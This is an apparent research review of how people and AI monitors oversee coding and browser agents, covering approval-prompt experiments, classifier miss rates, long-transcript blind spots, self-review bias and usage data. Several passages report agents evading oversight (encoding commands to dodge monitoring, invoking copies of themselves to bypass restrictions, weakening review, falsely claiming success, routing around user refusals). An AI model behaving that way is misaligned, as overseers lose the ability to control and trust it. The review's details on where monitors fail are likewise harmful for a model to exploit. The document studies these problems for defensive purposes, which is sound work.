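Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, another paper for the 2026 CHI conference. They used websites with 16 kinds of "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. Six agents first attempted the tasks alone. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when their written reasoning mentioned it, they tended to finish the task anyway. One agent, while subscribing to a content creator, also consented to personalised advertising because a trick question made consent look compulsory.

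Tang and colleagues then compared the best agent working alone, people working alone, and people who watched the agent and could take over at any moment. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, than unsupervised ones, but the pairs still fell for some. Watching the agent was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention. People working alone fell for dark patterns partly out of habit, and someone who always clicks through consent boxes presumably won't object when an agent does the same. The trick comes from the website and is visible on the screen, so the agent isn't hiding anything from the supervisor.

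Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed errors in step-by-step logs and felt overwhelmed by long ones, while summaries could hide the errors. Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which is a reliable way to check the work but removes the reason for using an agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for supervising agents that use computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

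By far the largest data set comes from a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from a coding agent, some of which steal passwords or destroy files. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by the game's author on scalex.dev, reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or roughly ten decisions per run at six seconds each. The average player missed about 34% of the threats, which by coincidence also made up about 34% of the commands.

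Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, at 64.7%. It runs a script from the project's own files, and the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Players missed 52.5% of the three threats of this kind, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to send data out or run hostile code. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files, which programmers do routinely.

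The players chose to play and their occupations are unknown, so this was not a trial of professional reviewers. One person could account for many runs. Players also knew they were looking for threats and were timed. The huge number of runs makes the percentages precise, but it doesn't make the players more representative of a company's security staff. The game is more useful for comparing commands, because the same group judged them all under the same conditions.

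The game is poor evidence of fatigue. Misses became more common towards the end of each run, and scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* says that fatigue sets in within the 60 seconds. But players may instead be hurrying to fit in a few more commands before time runs out, as the article also suggests.

Hossain and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the harmless ones. The prompt showed neither the user's restrictions nor the agent's earlier steps, so the result partly reflects this missing information.

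The worst result comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

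| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | What participants knew | Harmful requests they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | They should look for threats | 34% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | They were reviewing an agent's requests | 55% |
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | They were taking part in a coding study | 86% |

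People did much worse when the danger was rare and nobody had told them to expect it, as research on rare targets predicts. But the three experiments also used different people, commands and prompts, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

Anthropic used the study to promote "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides on most actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement doesn't include how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

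Anthropic also reports that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain the difference. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study is one of the few to measure whether people and an automated monitor miss the same things. The testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. They never saw the classifier's verdicts, so the difference seems to reflect a shared blind spot rather than deference.

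### Knowledge, time, order and trust

A reviewer may miss an error because they don't know enough to recognize it, don't have time to check, saw the AI's answer before thinking for themselves, or trust the AI too much. Most of the experiments don't separate these causes, which would require changing one while holding the others fixed.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much knowledge of the case helps. They showed another 20 volunteers the exact request, the user's restrictions and the agent's full history. These volunteers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% among the 20 who saw the conventional prompt. Missing evidence therefore explains a large part of the failures with the conventional prompt, but more than half of them remained when reviewers could see every relevant fact. These proportions are approximate because the groups were small. Lack of knowledge also leaves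 many misses unexplained in other studies, since Goulas and colleagues' teachers had all the facts they needed and Dratsch's radiologists had years of training, yet both groups still missed errors.

These studies test time pressure less than the other causes. None of them randomly assigned different deadlines to people reviewing the same material. The game gave everyone the same time limit, and Recchia and colleagues gave everyone about 20 minutes. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 39 seconds to decide with the full history and 16 seconds without it. A reviewer with a long queue might have the better evidence but no time to use it. A trial that varied both the evidence and the deadline could show how much of the benefit of better evidence is lost under time pressure.

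Researchers can test the effect of seeing the AI's answer first by varying when people see it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians and laypeople were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Recchia and colleagues recorded people's opinions before showing them the model's answer, but everybody saw the answer before doing research. In their title, they blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but to confirm it they would have needed a group that did the research before seeing the answer.

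A study that records people's first answers still needs to separate those who follow the AI from those who ignore it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, but an unchanged answer could mean that the physician ignored the model. The estimated odds ratio is also extremely imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

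Goulas and colleagues ran the cleanest test of trust, changing only the label, and found a modest effect. Other experiments have found too little trust. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong could not have shown this, because following the AI is then always a mistake. Studies that plant errors measure the harm from deference well, but they are a poor way to tell whether people defer too much overall.

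In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to the AI's predictions, yet also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can thus be sceptical of a monitor and still read less carefully because of its output, so telling that reviewer to trust the monitor less would not address the reduced effort.

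*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the gaze and physiological signals of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing. Such records can help distinguish a reviewer who never looked at the faulty line from one who read it and thought it was fine. Interviews are less reliable for this. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants could describe times when they had checked less, but may not have recognised it as it happened.

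Some apparent misses may also be reasonable choices. Players of the browser game approved a request to read a shell settings file 45.9% of the time. Many programmers keep passwords in that file, but many others keep nothing sensitive there. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants handled 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, and at the end said whether each action that had gone ahead was fine with them or not what they wanted. This is a sensible check, because an action that someone allowed and later regretted is much better evidence of a lapse than approval alone.

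### What short sessions leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, errors are common, the work is brief and participants know they are being studied. The game lasts a minute, the teachers' survey took about seven minutes and Hossain's sessions took about 20. Recchia's freelancers worked for weeks, but the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions throughout. Frequent errors give participants practice at spotting them and, as in Zhou and colleagues' trials, a reason to keep looking, whereas real reviewers may check an agent for months between serious errors.

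Anthropic's study comes closest to real conditions, since the dangerous command was rare and the testers didn't know to expect it. But it covered a single session in a test environment. Testers lose nothing by approving the deletion of a fake database, and might have checked the command more carefully if the database had been their own. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so 13.6% could be too low or too high for engineers at work.

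Short experiments are more trustworthy for comparing conditions, such as an AI label and a human label, than for estimating a miss rate that a company can use in planning. They also record only whether a person approves or corrects something. A reviewer at a company may recognise the danger and still hesitate to stop a project that colleagues are waiting for, and an experiment with strangers and no project can't reproduce that hesitation.

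A longer study seems feasible. If 100 engineers each approved 200 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 were a harmless fake of a dangerous command, each engineer would see about one fake a week. Six months would give roughly 2,500 observations, enough to show whether people catch fewer fakes over time. The engineers would have to consent beforehand, so they would know about the fakes, but they might well stop expecting them after a few months of ordinary work.

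## Blind spots of AI models that monitor agents

A model can review an agent's commands all day without getting bored. In an Anthropic study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the share that auto mode's classifier blocked stayed flat. But models have their own weaknesses as reviewers, and many of these cause misses even when no agent is trying to fool them.

### From a transcript to an alert

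According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, and many of the agent's actions bypass it. The agent can read files and search code without a check because these actions change nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

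For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or anything the tools returned. It has fixed instructions to judge what a command would actually do, and to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and a shorter list describes exceptions.

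The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
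| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| First verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the first verdict blocked, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no actions that everyone overlooked.

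Other monitors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a person gets involved. Raising the threshold from 10 to 35 on Turan's 100-point scale cut the share of safe actions sent to the reviewer from 88% to 26%. A monitor that answers yes or no also has a threshold, set implicitly by the wording of its instructions.

### Long transcripts

Coding agents often leave transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but tests of monitors rarely use transcripts longer than 100,000. *Classifier context rot*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes an experiment that added 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work to the start of transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The researchers had adjusted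 each model's instructions to keep false positives on clean transcripts below 2%, but they did not measure that rate precisely.

A monitor's miss rate can increase thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less. A monitor can therefore look nearly perfect on short transcripts and still perform poorly on long ones.

Models did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after, a monitor that answered without reasoning first caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. The researchers also added single, obviously harmful commands to a real coding session, such as one that uploads the user's data to an outside address. Models could recognise these commands as harmful when the transcript stopped right after them, but none of the three models caught all of them in the long version.

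Anthropic's flat block rate is consistent with this. Its classifier judges each action as the agent proposes it, using a transcript without the tool outputs. In that study, a long session meant 50 or more prompts. The risk is greatest for a company that gives its monitor a whole day's log and asks a single question about it.

### Harm that one transcript cannot show

Suppose that on Monday an agent loosens the permissions on a backup folder to repair a failed job. On Thursday another agent, in a new session, runs short of disk space and empties every folder it has permission to empty, including the backup folder. A monitor that reads each session separately may find nothing wrong with either.

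Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied a related problem, which is how much a single transcript can reveal at all. In the test, an assistant that serves several customers tells one of them a stored personal detail, and the monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to that customer or to somebody else. If both details are ordinary addresses, the two transcripts look alike. The limit for any monitor that reads one transcript is

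best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean transcripts passed, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of transcript differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if no transcript could be of both kinds.

Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal detail. When nothing distinguished leaked details from legitimate ones, all the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. In a follow-up comparison, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

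Reasoning cannot supply an answer that the transcript doesn't contain. Xu told models to imagine how the assistant would have replied if another customer's data had been different, but they still scored 50.4%. When given the result of an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two runs, they reached 90%. However, comparing only the requested detail raised false alarms on 0.9% of clean traffic but missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Checking for any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks and flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a model words its replies differently each time.

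These are synthetic cases and fairly old models, and comparing two runs of one request isn't the same as noticing damage that builds up over a week. On gradual damage, Xu cites an experiment with deliberate attacks spread over several code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked links between the changes cut the share of attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

### What the user allowed

Whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user asked for. Penetration testers, who attack clients' computer systems with permission, are an extreme example, since the same scan can be legal on one server and illegal on another. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 penetration-testing tasks, designed so that the most direct route crossed a limit the client had set. Five professional testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs and found that 7.7% broke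 the limits. Eight models then judged each call from the information available before it ran.

The median model caught 0.5% of the violations when given a general policy without the client's request, while the models caught between 60% and 94% when given the request. This is by far the largest effect of any blind spot in these experiments. The same models judged the same calls both times, so the difference has little to do with their ability.

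More context beyond that point helped some models and hurt others. When GLM-5.2 also received the agent's earlier tool calls, it caught 87% of violations instead of 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 43%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and base rate, also fell, from about 9% to 2.5%. Part of the change therefore came from a stricter standard for flagging, much as in people who watch for rare signals. GPT-5.4-mini got worse on both measures. With the full transcript, it caught 63% of violations instead of about 87% and flagged 15% of harmless calls instead of 13.5%. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between models mean little.

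A monitor that can see the user's request can still misinterpret it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

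Consent is harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the instruction is still recognisable as that agent's own idea.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a harsher test, which placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The cases were ambiguous by design, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The classifier reviewed 160 actions and missed 64 (70.3%) of the unauthorised ones among them. The software let the other 51 unauthorised actions through without consulting the classifier,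 so a better classifier could not have prevented them.

### The agent's own explanation

An agent can mislead a monitor through an honest mistake. If it mistakes a shared database for test data, it will describe it that way, and a monitor that reads the description may accept it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input. When it put the agent's messages and the tool results back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

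ScopeJudge permits a rough comparison with figures. Caldwell and colleagues gave the models the tool calls with summaries of their results, and then the whole transcript with the agent's reasoning:

| Model | Violations caught without the reasoning | With it | False positive rate without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 86% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 65% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
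| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 49% | 60% | 7.7% | 7.8% |

Seeing the whole transcript may have made Haiku too lenient, but it seems to have helped Nemotron. Neither this comparison nor Anthropic's isolates the effect of the agent's explanation, because the tool results changed at the same time. The case for hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor is reasonable but rests on thin evidence. Hiding it also has a drawback, because the reasoning sometimes reveals a bad plan before any action does.

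### Models that review their own work

Some developers ask an agent to review its own code before accepting it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models in this role in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). The models rated each action either in a new conversation, where the user supplied it as text, or in the conversation where they had just produced it.

When a model rated fixes to real programming problems in a new conversation, it ranked a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its fix in the same response that contained it. In one setting, models also became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where the leak occurred. The ranking figures alone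 don't give detection or false positive rates, which depend on the threshold the developer sets.

Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more, and the effect was weak or absent when another model had produced the action. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a separate Claude monitor is lenient toward a Claude agent. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the output of related models, but choosing between two answers is a different task from approving a harmful command. Two of the models in ScopeJudge had also produced some of the agent runs they judged, and Caldwell and colleagues did not check whether this made them lenient.

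A monitor with no leniency can still make the same mistake as the agent. For example, a folder name that misled the agent may also mislead another copy of the model. Khullar and colleagues' baseline result is mildly reassuring here. Models that reviewed their own fixes in a new conversation told working ones from broken ones almost perfectly, which would hardly be possible if whatever caused a mistake in writing the code also hid it in review. The result may not apply to mistakes about facts outside the code, such as who owns a database.

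Two reviewing models can also overlook the same flaw. Xu had two leading models check an early version of the leak test for flaws, and both approved all 40 kinds of detail. A simple count then revealed an unintended clue: the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. The second model's approval had added nothing, as one would expect when errors are correlated. Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's findings.

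Shared mistakes also make monitors hard to grade. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of misbehaviour monitors, names the lack of fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty. If researchers use a model to label the test cases, any mistake that the labelling model shares with the monitor counts as a correct answer.

### Weaker monitors and stronger ones

A trusted monitor that is weaker than the agent can fail to recognise what a command does even when it has the command's full text. The command may be in an encoding that the monitor decodes wrongly, or may change a setting in a cloud service that the monitor has little information about. The capability gap also tends to widen, because companies replace the agent with each new model but keep the same monitor.

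Xu distinguishes three causes of a monitor's errors. The evidence may be absent from the transcript, the monitor may lack the knowledge to interpret it, or the monitor may have both and fail to use them. A stronger model helps most when knowledge is missing. The models in the blood-group test presumably knew what an address looks like, and Xu found no clear relation between their general capability and their scores. But with nine models, the test would have detected only a strong relation.

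ScopeJudge's figures show what a stronger monitor buys. The average run had 49 tool calls, about 45 of them harmless, which gives these costs and false alarms per run:

| Monitor and what it received | Violations caught | Harmless calls flagged | False alarms per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, request only | 80% | 10.5% | 4.7 | $0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, request only | 91% | 19% | 8.6 | $0.09 |
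| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | 87% | 7.2% | 3.3 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 94% | 12.5% | 5.7 | $0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, full transcript | 84% | 8.1% | 3.7 | $0.86 |

Haiku catches nearly as many violations as Opus but raises three more false alarms per run. If a person has to check each one, the 12 cents saved by using Haiku isn't worth the extra work. Paying for Opus to read the full transcript looks like even worse value, since GLM-5.2 did better for less than a fifth of the price. The tasks tempted agents to break the rules, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer false alarms. Some of the apparent errors are also disputable, because the five professionals were unanimous on only 88% of the calls.

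At a million runs a day, as in the earlier example, GLM-5.2 would cost about $160,000 a day and Opus with full transcripts about $860,000. Few companies could afford to check every call at those prices, which is one reason to approve harmless kinds of action by rule.

The stronger model may not be worth its price on easier work. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared models at labelling nine kinds of failure in 100 runs on maths and general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 94.9% of the time for $0.31, and GPT-5.4 96.4% of the time for $4.89. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost matched GPT-5.4 for $0.17. These scores overstate how well every model detects failures if most runs contain few of the nine kinds, because a monitor that always answered "no" would then also score well. On Turan's deliberately hard commands, the stronger of two Claude models was only slightly better than the weaker one,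 and could safely let through only a very small share of the actions.

A company's most capable monitor can be hard to trust because it is often the same model as the agent, or a close relative. If training gave the agent an unwanted goal, the monitor may have that goal too and ignore harm it recognises. A weaker or older model is less likely to share the goal but more likely to miss the harm. Which risk matters more depends on what agents are doing wrong. Anthropic says most of the trouble with its own agents comes from overeagerness. As long as that is the main problem, there is a good case for using the stronger monitor, but that case weakens as agents become more capable of working against their overseers.

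### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including tool calls and the chain of thought, and the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An OpenAI researcher added that other monitors, some of them older models, also read each trajectory, which gives some protection if the main monitor shares the agent's faults.

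The monitor found agents encoding commands to get around monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

There were roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and none at the highest level. That was few enough for people to review, but it is weak evidence about how often the agents misbehave, because it could reflect either well-behaved agents or a high bar for raising an alert. The uncovered 0.1% may also be unrepresentative, since it is mainly bespoke and local set-ups. Although 30 minutes is fast for an audit, it is far too slow to stop a delete command.

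The monitor caught every case that employees reported, but the number of reports is unknown, which makes this result weaker evidence. If there were 30, the monitor could still miss about 10% of cases of that kind.

Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. Checking a monitor only against reported cases can therefore understate its miss rate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, and the classifier had blocked 137 of those. Checking the classifier against only those 143 commands would have given a miss rate of 4%, but it missed 11% of all 1,053.

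The absence of any alert at the highest level is similarly limited as evidence. If the monitor catches a share *d* of the most serious cases, and such cases occur independently, then seeing no alerts is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to about 3/*d* cases. That is about three if the monitor catches nine in ten, but 60 if it catches one in twenty, like the monitor that answered without reasoning on long transcripts. GPT-5.4 Thinking reasons before it answers, so the lower figure is probably more accurate, but the alert count alone isn't enough to confirm this.

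Rates from one company also don't carry over to another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI models to judge 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation behind the study. The study's chart shows that the judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own. For severe false or overconfident claims of success, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. The judges were the same for both sets, so different users, tasks and agents can evidently change the rate many times over. OpenAI's alerts may therefore describe its own engineers' work well but be a poor guide to agents elsewhere.

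## How people supervise agents in everyday use

Most people who supervise agents are programmers, not full-time reviewers of alerts. They keep an agent running alongside their own work and decide how much of its activity to look at. Product logs, surveys, complaints and fieldwork give some idea of what they do. Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real work, but it seldom shows whether a particular approval was a mistake.

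### Approvals, interruptions and switched-off prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. New users had Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around 10 sessions. (A turn is roughly the work an agent does between two user messages.) Anthropic concludes that people stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. That makes sense, since someone who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad one and rarely has to interrupt. The technology news site The Decoder viewed the same study less favourably, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more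 often".

Both readings are possible because turns vary in length. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% of the beginner's.

Some of the change with experience may arise because certain kinds of users are more likely to keep using Claude Code. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 before Anthropic published the study in February. Such heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges.

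Claude Code paused to ask users questions more often than they interrupted it. Much of their contact therefore depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and a confident mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, would give it no reason to ask.

According to later figures from Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had, as of June 2026, written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Some rules allow any shell command. Many more allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python script can also delete files. Anthropic also reported that about 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began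 with the prompts bypassed.

People who have switched the prompts off have chosen to watch the agent or check its work afterwards, which is different from leaving prompts unread. If they do neither, no one reads the log of what the agent did.

All these figures come from one company and concern its own product. Comparable figures for other agents would help show how much the prompts shape people's behaviour. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* groups coding agents by how long they work between human inputs and how much people are involved. This grouping can show how long people leave an agent alone, but approval rates by type of request would better show what they let it do.

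### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click "allow" by reflex. It also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would approve nearly all of them as well. Three invented users, each facing 10,000 requests, show how little the overall rate reveals:

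| User | Requests the user would not want | Unwanted requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything; the agent often oversteps | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Reads everything; the agent rarely oversteps | 10 | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 10 | 0.3 | 299.7 | 97% |

The careful user in the middle row refuses harmless requests for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another way to do the job. The approval rate doesn't distinguish this user from the one who reads nothing.

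Anthropic supports its reading by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Users evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If each decision independently had a 3% chance of displeasing the user, a plan with 16 decisions would be rejected 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), so the same level of care could produce both figures.

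The trend is also hard to interpret. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals has since more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at guessing what they want. The mix of people who still see prompts has probably changed too, since so many users have bypassed them.

Other measurements, such as reading time, would separate careful approval from inattention. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 16 seconds over a conventional prompt, and a user who approves an unfamiliar ten-line script in one second has not read it. But a one-second approval of a command the user sees every day is not evidence of inattention, and a long pause may only mean that the user was away. Reading time therefore has to be compared with the length and novelty of the request.

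Researchers could also ask people what they approved a few minutes earlier. Questions about unusual commands would be most useful, because anyone may forget a routine one. A user who cannot remember letting the agent read a file outside the project probably never took in the request.

A company could check its existing logs to see whether users refuse risky requests more often than safe ones. In the table, the careful users refuse every unwanted request, while the user who responds at random refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often.

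Planted requests are the most direct test because the researcher knows the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers allowed a dangerous command. Careful users who understood the command would have been unlikely to allow it, so inattention is the likelier explanation for many such approvals.

Even missing a planted problem does not always mean a person was inattentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, so a person can read the whole prompt and still not know what will happen.

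Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for falling review times, falling rates of disagreement and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. For example, reviewers who know their employer times them can simply wait ten seconds before clicking "allow".

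Harmful actions sometimes get past manual approval in ordinary work. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, a grading model found an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The flagged sessions were suspicious to begin with, so this rate does not apply to all sessions. Users' own standing rules may also have allowed some of these actions without a prompt.

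### What practitioners say they read

Logs record what users click but not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They recruited unpaid participants through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong opinions about permission prompts were probably more likely to take part.

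Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, including at least 24 people who did not say they read requests carefully.

These answers need not conflict, because many people decide at a glance which requests to read. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. The most-missed threat in the browser game, `npm run analyze`, did not look dangerous.

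The interviews suggest several reasons why people become less careful when overseeing agents. One person who saw similar requests again and again said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another described a three-hour deadline and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Nearly a third of survey respondents said that they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, which may be a reasonable adjustment. But one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

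When a user refuses a request, an agent often looks for another way to do the same thing. This is useful if the user objected only to the specific command, but alarming if they didn't want it done at all. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

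Of the practitioners, 57.9% asked for persistent information or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning early or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important actions easier to find. That fits the answers better than simply recording more, although an unread log may still help an investigator later.

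People judge their own attention poorly, so they may supervise agents less carefully than these answers suggest. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves aloud, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers' accounts of how they reviewed code differed from what they actually did.

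In one study of shared projects, proposed code changes written with AI were merged faster and drew fewer recorded comments and reviews than changes written by people alone. Reviewers may have scrutinised these changes less, or the changes may have been simpler and needed less discussion.

### Complaints about damaged files

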